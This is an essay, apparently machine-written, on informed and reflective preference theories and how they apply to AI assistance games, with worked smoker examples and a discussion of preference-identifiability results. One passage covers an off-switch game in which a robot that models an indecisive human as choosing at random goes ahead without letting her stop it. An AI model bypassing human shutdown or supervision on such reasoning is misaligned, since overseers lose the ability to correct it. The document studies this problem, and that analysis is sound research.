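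Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, compares the improved self to a watch. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism before relying on it, because the time does not depend on the watch and a well-kept watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to charge it. Similarly, correcting the smoker's beliefs and giving her a calm year to think makes sense if there is already a right answer about what is good for her and these conditions help her find it. Her preferences are then only evidence of that answer. If instead her preferences make things good for her, Enoch sees no reason to prefer the ones she would have after a calm year to the ones she has now.

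A designer may choose the calm year over, say, a month of parties because people tend to come out of calm years wanting sensible things. That designer has a view of what is good for the smoker and has picked the procedure that produces it. It would be simpler to program the assistant to promote health, and the designer should not describe it as serving the smoker's preferences.

In Enoch's view, theorists can't justify appealing to informed preferences just by showing that they yield more plausible verdicts than actual ones, since many theories could be built to do that. Nor does it help that people ordinarily trust their wants more when they are well informed. He thinks they do so because they take themselves to be finding out about something independent of them, so their practice supports the watch analogy. He concedes that the objection doesn't apply to someone who holds that ordinary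 thinking about value is partly mistaken and offers idealized preferences as a replacement. Sobel points out that Lewis, Brandt and Railton all presented their theories more or less in that spirit, so the concession is broad.

Sobel's main reply is that Enoch has overlooked the obvious reason for idealizing. A person who wants something under a false impression of it does not, in a sense, want the thing as it is. If a smoker wants "light" cigarettes because she believes they are harmless, she wants a harmless cigarette, which doesn't exist. Correcting her belief makes her desire more truly a desire for the actual cigarettes. Sobel compares this to finding out which flavor of ice cream someone likes best. The tester cleans the person's palate between spoonfuls, varies the order and makes sure they are equally hungry each time. We can see that these are good precautions without having an opinion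 about which flavor should win, and the tester could run the test blind.

The argument is persuasive, but only for cases like the first smoker's. It justifies giving people accurate beliefs and an accurate sense of what their options would be like, because a desire based on an inaccurate picture is not a desire for what they would actually get. It does not justify also giving them a calm year, coherent desires or a better character. The second smoker already understood cigarettes, and her earlier desire was for exactly what she got. If Sobel is right, there is a reason to correct someone's beliefs that does not depend on the designers' own views about how she should live, but designers still need a reason to prefer her revised ends to her present ones.

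He also doubts that philosophers rig their idealizations to get the answers they like. Hardly anyone can tell what a fully informed person would want, so a philosopher who wanted to rig the result would have picked something easier to predict. This argument is weaker for designers of machines, who cannot leave the answer unknown. The assistant that canceled everybody's cigarettes relied on its designer's figure of 70 percent, and a designer who disapproved of smoking could have entered 90.

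Another reply counts only some of a person's actual desires. Donald Hubin gives authority only to intrinsic desires, those for things wanted for their own sake. Finding out that the cigarettes are harmful then shows the first smoker how to get what she already wants, and she doesn't need to consult an imaginary person. Enoch answers that Hubin, too, has to explain why some of a person's desires count and others don't. Sobel uses this answer against Enoch. If the only safe position is to count every actual desire, however ill-informed, because anything else would be alien to the person, then asking locals which restaurant is good ought to feel alien too. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

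Railton's text suggests accepting the watch analogy instead. He says that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances, and that Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them because of those same facts. Railton compares this to radioactive decay: a perfectly informed physicist would give the right odds because the odds are a feature of the uranium and don't depend on the physicist's opinion. On this view, the improved self tracks facts that are independent of its own opinion but still about Lonnie. That makes the target less like a preference than the phrase "what he would want" suggests. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the analysis either lacks authority over what the person should do or becomes circular.

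Another option is to let the person choose the conditions. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) observe in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that requirements such as full information, freedom from pressure and time to ponder are themselves preferences about preferences, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of life. If the smoker is one of them, a calm year is the wrong test for her. Yudkowsky's clause about extrapolating as people wish also suggests letting people choose. This is probably the most direct answer to Enoch, since the procedure's authority now comes from her. But she has to choose the procedure before she is improved, while she still has the beliefs and cravings that made improvement seem necessary.

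### The phrase in AI policy

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) lists informed preferences as one of several possible targets for AI. A machine with this target would do what a person would want it to do if they were rational and informed. Gabriel distinguishes this from following instructions, satisfying the preferences people reveal in their behavior, and promoting their interests. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 uses the idea more modestly. It says that whether someone's reliance on the model for a task is acceptable depends partly on whether they would endorse it on reflection, in the everyday sense of the phrase. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, asked models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. That is closer to the diamond in box B, since the user's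 ends don't change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving up preferences as the target. An assistant would instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. If Enoch is right, this proposal at least makes it explicit that the standard comes from somewhere other than the user's wants.

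## Does every person have one set of reflective preferences?

Suppose a designer picks one of these accounts, say Railton's, and builds an assistant to serve the smoker's θ*. The assistant has to estimate what a fully informed version of her would want for her. That estimate can be right or wrong only if the account gives one answer for each person. Several philosophers argue that it gives no answer, or many.

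### Lives that have to be lived to be known

Full information seems at first to make hard comparisons easier. The woman with two job offers can't tell whether a life near her family would be better than a life abroad, because the two have so little in common. Rosati sees the appeal of an advisor who knows both lives completely. The advisor's preference would rank lives that seem impossible to compare, even if the woman never learned what it was.

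Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable because some lives have to be lived before anyone can judge them, and living one life can make a person unfit to judge another. If the woman's advisor first spends thirty years abroad, she comes to the home-town life missing a foreign city and never learns what that life is like for someone who didn't leave. If she lives the home-town life first, she has the same problem with the life abroad.

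Sobel considers a repair in which the advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and at the end recovers all her memories at once. He objects that she might go mad, and that remembering a life is very different from living it, so she may misjudge every life when she finally compares them. An idealized version of the woman at thirty may also give different advice from an idealized version of her at fifty, and it seems arbitrary to prefer either. Finally, an advisor used to perfection might see the actual woman's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

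Murphy quotes what is probably Sobel's deepest point, that the limitations we idealize away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". The woman may treasure an evening with her father partly because there won't be many more, and an advisor with time for every possible life no longer has that reason.

There are good replies to parts of Sobel's argument. *Against utilitarianism*, a blog post that goes through it premise by premise, says the weak point is the demand that the judge never err. No method of judging lives could meet that demand, and people compare things well enough without meeting it. The post also reports a reply by Anton Tupa, who denies that a judge has to take up a life's point of view to assess it. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay that tests coherent extrapolated volition against Sobel's objections.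 If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that to count now as a reason to give him any. He would rather have his present values judge the possible experiences. This provides a single standpoint, but it is largely the one that the reflective reading was meant to improve on.

The essay distinguishes two uses of an ideal advisor. Philosophers such as Railton use the advisor to define what is good for a person, whereas Yudkowsky needs only a reasonably accurate way to find it out, which can still work despite some errors. The assistance game also needs a definition, because θ* appears in the reward function. If θ* just means whatever the advisor would prefer, there is no separate fact for her to get wrong. If her verdict then depends on which life she lived last, θ* has no definite value.

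### When the choice changes the judge

Even a single fully informed self might have no authority over the actual person. Rosati argues, according to Norlin's (1995) review, that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Suppose full information would leave the smoker caring mainly about mathematics. Her informed self might give advice that suits a mathematician, and the smoker could fairly ask what it had to do with her. Rosati also doubts that one person could have all the information, because appreciating a life takes particular traits, and nobody is both timid enough to appreciate a cautious life and bold enough to appreciate an adventurous one. Railton's formula helps a little because his advisor must consider the smoker's actual situation, but the advisor still weighs it by her own concerns.

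In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes how this problem arises in ordinary lives, through choices such as whether to have a child. Having a child teaches people something they could not have learned otherwise and also changes what they want, whereas tasting the durian in Russell's example teaches a person something without changing their tastes. A man who prefers to stay childless might, as a father, be unwilling to give up his daughter for anything. Both preferences are sincere, and the father's is better informed, but having the child also created it. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become. That is a sensible way to decide, but it doesn't tell an assistant whether θ* is the man's earlier preference or his later one.

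Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives a harder case. Someone knows that if they marry, they will wish they had stayed single, and that if they stay single, they will wish they had married. The woman with the job offers may face the reverse and be glad of whichever job she took. An assistant that scored each future by the preferences the person would have in it would rate both jobs ideal, and both marriage and single life bad. More information doesn't help, because the person in each case already knows how her preferences would change.

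### The same two arguments in either order

People can also end up with different preferences after learning the same facts. Velleman objects to Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy that a fact can be represented in many ways, and that these move people differently. A smoker could learn that half of people like her die early, or that half of them don't. She could see a graph, or spend an afternoon on a lung ward. All of these are accurate, so Brandt needs a reason to prefer one of them.

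Loeb asks a related question about when the learning should stop. Brandt limits the information to the science of the person's own time. What was good for a smoker in 1930 would then differ from what is good for an identical smoker now, merely because of what scientists had published, and Loeb finds this implausible. Without the limit, though, any conclusion about what is good for someone might change with the next piece of information.

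The order in which someone learns things can affect their reflective preferences, even when the content is fixed and nobody makes a mistake. The smoker from the last section knew that her risk of an early death was 50 percent, and she valued smoking at 20 and an early death at −30. Suppose she will hear two arguments, each of which would persuade her if she heard it first.

The argument from dependence is that most of the pleasure of a cigarette is relief from a craving that the last cigarette caused. If the smoker hears this argument first, she concludes that such relief is hardly a gain and cuts the value of the pleasure from 20 to 8. Smoking is now worth 8 − 15 = −7, so she quits. She has also learned to distrust how things feel. When she later hears the argument from experience, which is that a life should be judged by how good its hours feel rather than how many there are, she rejects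 it and still values an early death at −30.

If she hears the argument from experience first, she accepts it and minds an early death less, at −16. Smoking is now worth 20 − 8 = 12 to her. When she then hears that the pleasure is mostly relief from craving, she still values it at 20, because she has just decided that how things feel is what matters, and relief feels good wherever the craving came from, so she goes on smoking.

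Both outcomes are stable. In either case she knows all the facts, doesn't contradict herself, and has an answer to the argument she rejected, so rereading the arguments would not change her mind. Hearing them at the same time would not help, since she would still have to think about one of them first. This also creates a separate problem, because an assistant that controlled the order would in effect control her conclusion.

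Nothing in this example makes one order correct, and the same is true of many other choices the designer has to make, such as how long the person reflects, whether she does it alone, and how much weight she gives to simple principles relative to her reactions to particular cases. As with Enoch's watch, people can check a method only against an independent answer, and there is none if θ* is defined as whatever the method produces. The designer could add a second round of reflection to check the first, but somebody would have to decide how to run that round too, and there is no obvious place to stop.

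In the example of the assistant that canceled everybody's cigarettes, each person had one θ*, which the machine didn't know. But this woman has two, and a machine that knew everything about her would still find both.

### What could take the place of a single θ*

One reply is to accept both results, so that θ* becomes a set of rankings, and to have the machine act only where the rankings agree. The machine could still do plenty. Both of the smoker's possible selves would rather pay less for the same cigarettes, for example, so the assistant can look for a cheaper shop. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* recommends treating two lives as incomparable when some informed selves prefer one and some prefer the other. He compares this to the word "bald", which would be worse if its definition drew a sharp line between two nearly identical heads.

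When the rankings disagree, the assistant still has to either place the weekly order or not. If it may depart from a default only when the rankings agree, the default settles every disputed case. She gets her cigarettes if the default is to buy what she currently wants, but not if it is to buy nothing.

A set of rankings doesn't give each action a single number, so the machine also has no objective to maximize in the ordinary sense. A cautious rule would have it choose the action with the best worst-case value. If quitting counts as 0, smoking is worth −7 or 12, so the assistant cancels the order to avoid the −7. If smoking counts as 0 instead, quitting is worth 7 or −12, and the same rule has the assistant renew the order. The decision changes with the designer's choice of zero, even though her preferences stay the same.

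A designer can recover a single objective by weighting the procedures. This turns θ* into a probability distribution, and the machine maximizes the average reward. Mathematically, this is the same averaging that turned the partly informed game back into an ordinary one, so the theorems still apply. But no evidence about her could correct these weights, because they don't measure the chance that she is one kind of person or another. If the designer gives the quitting result a weight of 0.7, smoking is worth 0.3 × 12 − 0.7 × 7 = −1.3, and the assistant cancels. With a weight of 0.6, smoking is worth 0.4 × 12 − 0.6 × 7 = 0.6, and the assistant renews.

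Averaging also requires the numbers in the two rankings to be on the same scale. The self who goes on smoking values the pleasure at 20 and an early death at −16. Multiplying both numbers by 1.875 gives 37.5 and −30, which represent the same preferences, since she would make the same choices at any level of risk. But smoking is now worth 37.5 − 15 = 22.5, and with a weight of 0.7 on quitting the average is 0.3 × 22.5 − 0.7 × 7 = 1.85. The assistant therefore renews the order, although the rankings and their weights are the same as before.

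Voting avoids the need for that scale. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* favors a version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary parliament, in which many extrapolated versions of a person vote and trade with each other. This answers Sobel's complaint about too many voices, and no member has to live through every life. But the designer has to choose the members, and the essay concedes that a random selection could produce "a vote by the mad" if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane.

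Votes can also fail to settle anything. Suppose the woman with the job offers could also keep her present job, and three ways of reflecting would leave her with these rankings:

- home town, then abroad, then present job;
- abroad, then present job, then home town;
- present job, then home town, then abroad.

Two of her three possible selves prefer the home town to going abroad, two prefer going abroad to her present job, and two prefer her present job to the home town. So whichever option is chosen, a majority prefers another. Giving two points for a first place and one for a second also produces a tie, with three points for each job. Trading might break the tie if one self cared much more than the others, but then the parliament would need a way to compare how much they care.

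The third reply is to use her present attitudes to choose the procedure, so that θ* is again a single point. If she would rather hear the argument from dependence first, then her θ* is to quit. This seems to respect her more than using a designer's weights does, and it may be enough where people have firm views about how to make up their minds. But she may have no view about the order, or her view may change from day to day. Her view about how to reflect could also be mistaken, and if that view defines θ*, no amount of reflection counts as correcting it.

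The order she would choose after reflecting depends on how she reflects. If she quit, she would recommend hearing the argument from dependence first, because it teaches people not to be fooled by their feelings, but if she went on smoking, she would recommend the other order. A procedure can easily lead people to approve of it afterward, and brainwashing probably could too.

She could also look at both possible selves and simply decide which to follow, as many people seem to do with large questions. On this view, her decision partly creates her θ* rather than revealing it. Before she decides, the machine has nothing definite to learn, and its best course may be to avoid closing off either option.

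The last reply is that the differences are small in practice. This is plausible for mistaken beliefs. The other smoker from the last section, who thought her risk was 10 percent when it was 50, will quit once she knows the truth, and the order of the evidence shouldn't matter much if she weighs it all correctly. It is also plausible for catastrophes, since hardly any way of reflecting would leave people wanting one. But a machine doesn't need an elaborate θ* to avoid catastrophes, because people already want to avoid them. People appeal to reflection most in cases like smoking, careers and children, where it can change a person's goals. In these cases, different ways of reflecting are most likely to lead to different preferences, though nobody has measured how often they do.

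### Values that do not share a scale

So far, each way of reflecting has produced a complete ranking. But the woman with the job offers might reflect once, under ideal conditions, and settle on the view that closeness to her family and interesting work are both important and that no exchange rate exists between them. Her θ* would be unique, but it would be an incomplete ordering because she would leave some pairs of options unranked.

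Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize AI researchers for ruling this out. Using a reward function assumes that people have complete preferences, because it gives every outcome a number and any two numbers can be compared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representations that don't assume this. One is a list of numbers. If the home-town job scores 8 for family and 3 for work, and the job abroad scores 4 and 9, neither is at least as good on both counts, so the list leaves them unranked. Another home-town job scoring 8 and 5 would beat the first one. An interval, which might record only that an option is worth between 3 and 8, can also leave options unranked. They add that people sometimes, but not always, put their values on one scale to make a choice. They think learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to do this.

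Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show what can happen in an assistance game when the machine assumes that the person can always choose. (Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to take absolute priority over another, and the paper uses them for shutdown commands.) In their version of the off-switch game, the robot learns from messages the human sends about which options they prefer. The robot always stays under human supervision if the human is rational, but if the human's rationality is limited, it does so only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty about what the human wants.

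They then prove that a person forced to choose between options they can't compare will look less than fully rational to the robot. If offered the same pair more than once, the person may pick at random and so contradict an earlier choice. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a common way of training language models forces such choices, because it asks people to pick the better of two answers without letting them say the two are incomparable.

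Suppose the woman who accepted the home-town job on Monday and withdrew on Wednesday picks each job half the time. An ordinary Boltzmann-rational model can fit this by assigning the jobs equal value. Now the home-town employer offers a slightly higher salary. If she valued the jobs equally, she would start to favor the home-town job, but she still picks each half the time, because a little more money doesn't help her weigh her family against her work. The model can fit both observations only if β is 0, so the machine concludes that she chooses at random, even though she may understand both jobs perfectly well.

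If the machine applies that conclusion to her other decisions, it has little reason to let her stop it. In the earlier off-switch example, going ahead was worth 2, while waiting for a person was worth 6 if they judged the plan correctly and −4 if they judged it wrongly. If the person decides at random, waiting is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the machine would go ahead without her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that their results about deference apply to people like her only if the machine's model allows incomplete preferences.

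That remedy deals with gaps in θ_now, which the person can report and which may show up when she changes her mind. Gaps in θ* are harder to see. The smoker who has not heard either argument wants cigarettes and buys the same number every week, and her purchases would not show that she could reach either of two conclusions on reflection.

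## Can behavior alone reveal what someone would want on reflection?

Suppose for simplicity that each person would reach exactly one conclusion on reflection. Then θ* is a definite fact about the person, and an assistant that knew θ* could write the right shopping list. But the assistant has to infer θ* from evidence, which in an assistance game is mostly what the person does now.

### Two steps from reflection to action

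Take a man who smokes and who, like the smoker in the earlier examples, acts on θ_now without knowing his θ*. To predict an action a from θ*, the machine has to add up the ways of getting there, one for each value that θ_now might have:

P(a | θ*) = Σ P(a | θ_now) × P(θ_now | θ*).

Here P(a | θ_now) is the human model and P(θ_now | θ*) is the model of reflection.

The formula assumes that θ* affects his actions only through θ_now. This is reasonable because a conclusion he would reach after a year of thinking can't influence what he buys today. Something that would push him toward that conclusion, such as the memory of his father's cough, can influence him today only as part of his present state of mind, so it belongs in θ_now.

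The machine has to reason in the other direction, from actions to θ*. By the rules of probability,

P(θ* | data) = Σ P(θ* | θ_now) × P(θ_now | data).

The data appear only in the last factor. As the machine observes him, if its human model is correct, P(θ_now | data) approaches 1 for his actual θ_now and 0 for every other value. The sum therefore approaches a single term, P(θ* | θ_now). The designer fixed that term in advance by choosing a prior over θ* and a model of reflection. Further observations can't change it, because they provide information only about θ_now, which the machine has already inferred.

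### The smoker with unlimited data

Suppose that on reflection the man would either keep smoking or quit, and that the machine starts with even odds. He smokes for years, until the machine is certain that he wants to smoke now. The probability that he would quit on reflection then depends on how common it is to want to smoke now, both among people who would keep smoking on reflection and among people who would quit.

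Suppose a machine starts with a 0.50 probability that a man who wants to smoke now would quit on reflection. One designer thinks people mostly want now what they would want on reflection. She assumes that 90 percent of those who would keep smoking want to smoke now, compared with 10 percent of those who would quit, so her machine lowers the probability to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.10. Another designer, thinking of addiction, assumes that 50 percent of those who would keep smoking want to smoke now, compared with 90 percent of those who would quit. His machine raises the probability to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. If a designer makes the two percentages equal, the probability stays at 0.50.

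The table shows how the machine's belief changes under the Boltzmann-rational human model from the coffee example. At β = 1, a person accepts a cigarette with probability 0.73 if they want to smoke and 0.27 if they don't.

| Assumed share who want to smoke now | P(would quit) before any data | After 1 cigarette | After 3 | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 of those who would keep, 0.1 of those who would quit | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
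| 0.5 of those who would keep, 0.9 of those who would quit | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| The same share of both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Two of the machines respond in opposite ways to the same cigarette purchases. If an assistant earns 1 for matching θ* and 0 otherwise, one renews the man's order and the other cancels it. Both predict his purchases equally well, so his purchases can't show that either is wrong.

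Watching more people doesn't help. Suppose a machine observes a whole city and learns that 70 percent of its people want to smoke. That fits the addiction model if half of them would want to quit on reflection, since the average of 0.5 and 0.9 is 0.7. It also fits the other model if 75 percent would keep smoking on reflection, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. A resident who wants to smoke has a 64 percent chance of wanting to quit on reflection under the addiction model, but only about a 4 percent chance under the other.

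Statisticians face this situation when even unlimited data would only narrow an unknown quantity to a range. *Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models* (2024) divides a prior into an "updatable" part, about the distribution of the observed data, and a "non-updatable" part, about what lies behind that distribution. For the smoker, P(θ* | θ_now) is non-updatable. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) points out that a decision that relies on such a prior still depends on it however much data arrives. The paper considers instead collecting every prior that fits the data and choosing the action whose worst case is least bad.

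For the smoker, every probability from 0 to 1 that he would want to quit on reflection fits the data. If the assistant renews his order, the worst case is that he would want to quit. If it cancels the order, the worst case is that he would want to keep smoking. Either mistake has a loss of 1. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case expected loss to 0.5, and no other method does better. The rule reflects the assistant's ignorance, but few people would want a household assistant that worked this way.

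### When the human model is missing too

With a correct human model, the machine has so far been able to work out what the man wants now. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a machine could learn without such a model.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is a reward function with values between −1 and 1, and p is a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, which states what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's intelligence, biases and bad habits. They then assume the machine knows the person's policy π perfectly, so it can predict everything the person will do. A pair is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π, and the machine has to find out which compatible pair is the right one.

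"Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. So behavior alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

Three compatible pairs are especially simple. Suppose that the man can smoke or abstain, and always smokes.

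| Pair | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | How the planner chooses | What this implies about him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | 0 | 0 | Smokes whatever the rewards are | He wants nothing and smokes anyway |
| (p_g, R_π) | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest immediate reward | He wants exactly what he does |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest immediate reward | He hates smoking and always does what he likes least |

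If he smoked at home and abstained at work, R_π would give 1 to smoking at home and 1 to abstaining at work, so it only restates his behavior as a list of rewards. A machine that accepted the pair with zero rewards would have no reason to do anything for him. With R_π, it would help him keep doing exactly what he does. With −R_π, it would try to reverse everything he does, including brushing his teeth.

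Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that a robot whose reward signal may be false can't guarantee a regret below half of the largest possible regret without an assumption about how the signal may be false. Regret is the value of the best policy for the true reward function minus the value of the policy the robot follows. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to machines that learn from irrational people.

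The reason is that any reward function could have the opposite sign. Suppose that smoking is worth 1 to the man and abstaining −1, or the reverse, and that the assistant renews his order with probability q. Its regret is 2(1 − q) if he likes smoking and 2q if he hates it. The two add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more, which is half the largest possible regret. Tossing a coin gives a regret of exactly 1 in either case.

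This bound describes the worst case without showing that it is likely. It matters only if the machine gives significant weight to the possibility that the man hates everything he appears to enjoy, which most people would dismiss at once. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that a general preference for simple explanations is not enough to rule it out.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

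When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

By this measure, the three pairs in the table are close to the simplest possible. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the man's policy, because a program that contains the pair can compute the policy with a short extra instruction that applies the planner to the reward function. Each pair in the table is also only slightly more complex than the policy, because a program can build it from the policy in a few short steps. For (p_π, 0), for example, the program writes out the policy and attaches a reward of zero.

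A sensible description of a person's preferences and biases is probably longer than a description of their behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible description has to include the strength of this bias and many others, and somebody has to decide which parts of the behavior count as biases. The behavior doesn't contain those decisions, so they make the description longer. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that the sensible description is longer as a conjecture with supporting arguments, because a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and finding one would solve much of the problem.

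A designer could exclude all three odd pairs in the table by requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. But this would probably still allow other odd pairs that divide the complexity more evenly, for instance by using one odd pair in half of the situations and a different one in the rest. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

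The reversed version of a sensible description is harder to exclude. Suppose the man's health is worth 1 to him and nicotine 0.5, but craving triples the weight of nicotine when he chooses. He compares 1.5 with 1 and smokes. A machine using this description would help him quit, because abstaining is worth more to him.

His behavior also fits a description with the signs reversed, in which his health is worth −1, nicotine is worth −0.5, and the planner picks the option with the lowest total. Craving still triples the weight of nicotine, so he compares −1.5 with −1 and smokes. The two descriptions predict the same choices in every situation. But a machine that accepted the reversed one would keep him smoking, because under that description losing his health is the better outcome.

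In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, a planner p and reward function R form a pair (p, R). This pair has a counterpart (−p, −R), where −p reverses the sign of any reward function and then proceeds as p would. The two reversals cancel, so both pairs produce the same policy. The counterpart is also about as simple as the original, because a program that picks the lowest number is as short as one that picks the highest, and a list of penalties is as short as a list of rewards.

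A designer could technically avoid this problem by choosing a programming language in which the correct pair has a very short program and its twin a very long one, since a program's length depends on the language. But the designer would already have to know the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their results to languages that can carry out a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in short programs.

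### What people assume about each other

People infer each other's wants all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are premises about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation can't supply these premises. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

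Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob, who has been playing very confidently, can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. Alice stays in. She may want to win money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to him, have concluded from his confidence that he does have them, and want to flatter him by losing. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain what she did. An observer who could read her internal reasoning might be able to tell which goal she had, but only by knowing what each part of it referred to.

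In practice, an observer would watch how Alice plays when she already knows Bob's cards. That would work only because the observer already makes many assumptions about how people pursue money and romance.

People also only partly share these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore don't think a machine can simply adopt a person's own view of which of their actions are irrational.

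### What remains when the planner is known

Suppose that psychologists agree on the right normative assumptions and work out the man's planner exactly. The machine can then infer nearly everything about what he wants now. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the known result for people who choose by a softened rule like the Boltzmann one. If the machine knows how the environment works and how heavily the person discounts the future, behavior determines the reward function up to a "state-dependent potential". Roughly, this is a bonus for being in a situation that the person pays back on leaving it. Such bonuses make no difference to which actions are best in that environment, so an assistant there doesn't need to know about them. (Less is possible with people who are still learning to act well. For learners whose losses from bad choices become negligible in the long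 run, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that in general a machine can infer only their preferred action in each situation.)

The gap between θ_now and θ* matters here because the assistant has to renew the order or cancel it, and it can't work out which to do even if it knows the planner exactly. In his post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong objects that assistance games falsely assume that people know their own values and that they are rational, or irrational only in one specific way. A correct planner would fix the assumption about rationality, but not the one about self-knowledge.

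Armstrong and Mindermann's first proof also applies to this gap. Let g be the rule that leads from the man's reflective preferences to his current ones, so that his policy is p(g(R*)). For any R*, there is a g that ignores it and returns what he wants now. Mathematically, one could treat p and g as a single planner, which makes the problem of reflection a special case of their theorem. But it is useful to keep them apart, because researchers would have to study them differently. They could test many claims about p by watching people choose, once they had agreed on what counts as an error, but g concerns a process of reflection that most people never go through.

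A preference for simplicity also fails here, but in a different way. The simplest g leaves preferences unchanged, so a machine that favored simple models of reflection would conclude that people already want what they would want on reflection. It would then act as if it considered only their current preferences.

### Perfect prediction

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers an extreme case of predicting behavior, in which a machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use this table to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He thinks this problem is wide open.

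Christiano argues that predictive accuracy, the usual standard in machine learning, is not enough here. By that standard the table is already perfect, but a machine that followed it would act exactly as the person would, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine needs an error model that identifies the mistakes, which he calls "the main affair". Accuracy can't be used to choose the error model, because the table correctly predicts that the man will smoke whether or not smoking is a mistake. Simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people do roughly the right thing. Christiano doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that progress in cognitive science might show that the question was never well defined.

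The man's complete table does contain information about θ* that ordinary data lack. It covers any sequence of observations, including one in which he learns everything about smoking, spends a calm year thinking about it, and then meets a friend who offers him a cigarette. If a reflection procedure consists of what a person sees, hears and reads, the machine can look up how he would behave at the end of it. If it also had his planner, it could infer what he would want by then. So the proof about unlimited data applies to data from ordinary life but not to a complete table.

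Somebody would still have to decide which entry in the table counts as reflection. The smoker in the last section reached opposite conclusions depending on which of two arguments she heard first. Her table includes what she would do after hearing them in either order, after a month of parties, and after brainwashing. In practice, a machine can observe only the entries for situations a person actually encounters. It would have to estimate the rest, and estimating what she would do after a calm year requires another model of reflection.

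### A few mild assumptions

Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward function would let a machine infer the rest from data.

Practical experience gives some support to that hope. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behavior. Researchers in both fields assume that people maximize expected reward, apart from random influences. The survey describes a model of travelers' route preferences, with 360 million parameters, that learned from 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Few drivers would want a different route after a year of reflection, so the difference between θ_now and θ* hardly matters for this task.

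It is less clear how much harm slightly wrong assumptions do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that a very mild error in the human model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also show that small, deliberately constructed biases can have arbitrarily bad effects. But they identify reasonable assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. The harm therefore depends largely on whether real people's biases resemble the constructed ones.

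Errors in the model of reflection have a smaller effect. With even prior odds, the odds that the smoker would quit on reflection equal P(wants now | would quit) divided by P(wants now | would keep). A designer who enters 0.1 and 0.9 when the correct values are 0.2 and 0.9 gets a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.18. This error is modest but permanent, whereas a few weeks of the smoker's purchases would have corrected the wrong starting odds on whether he wants to smoke now.

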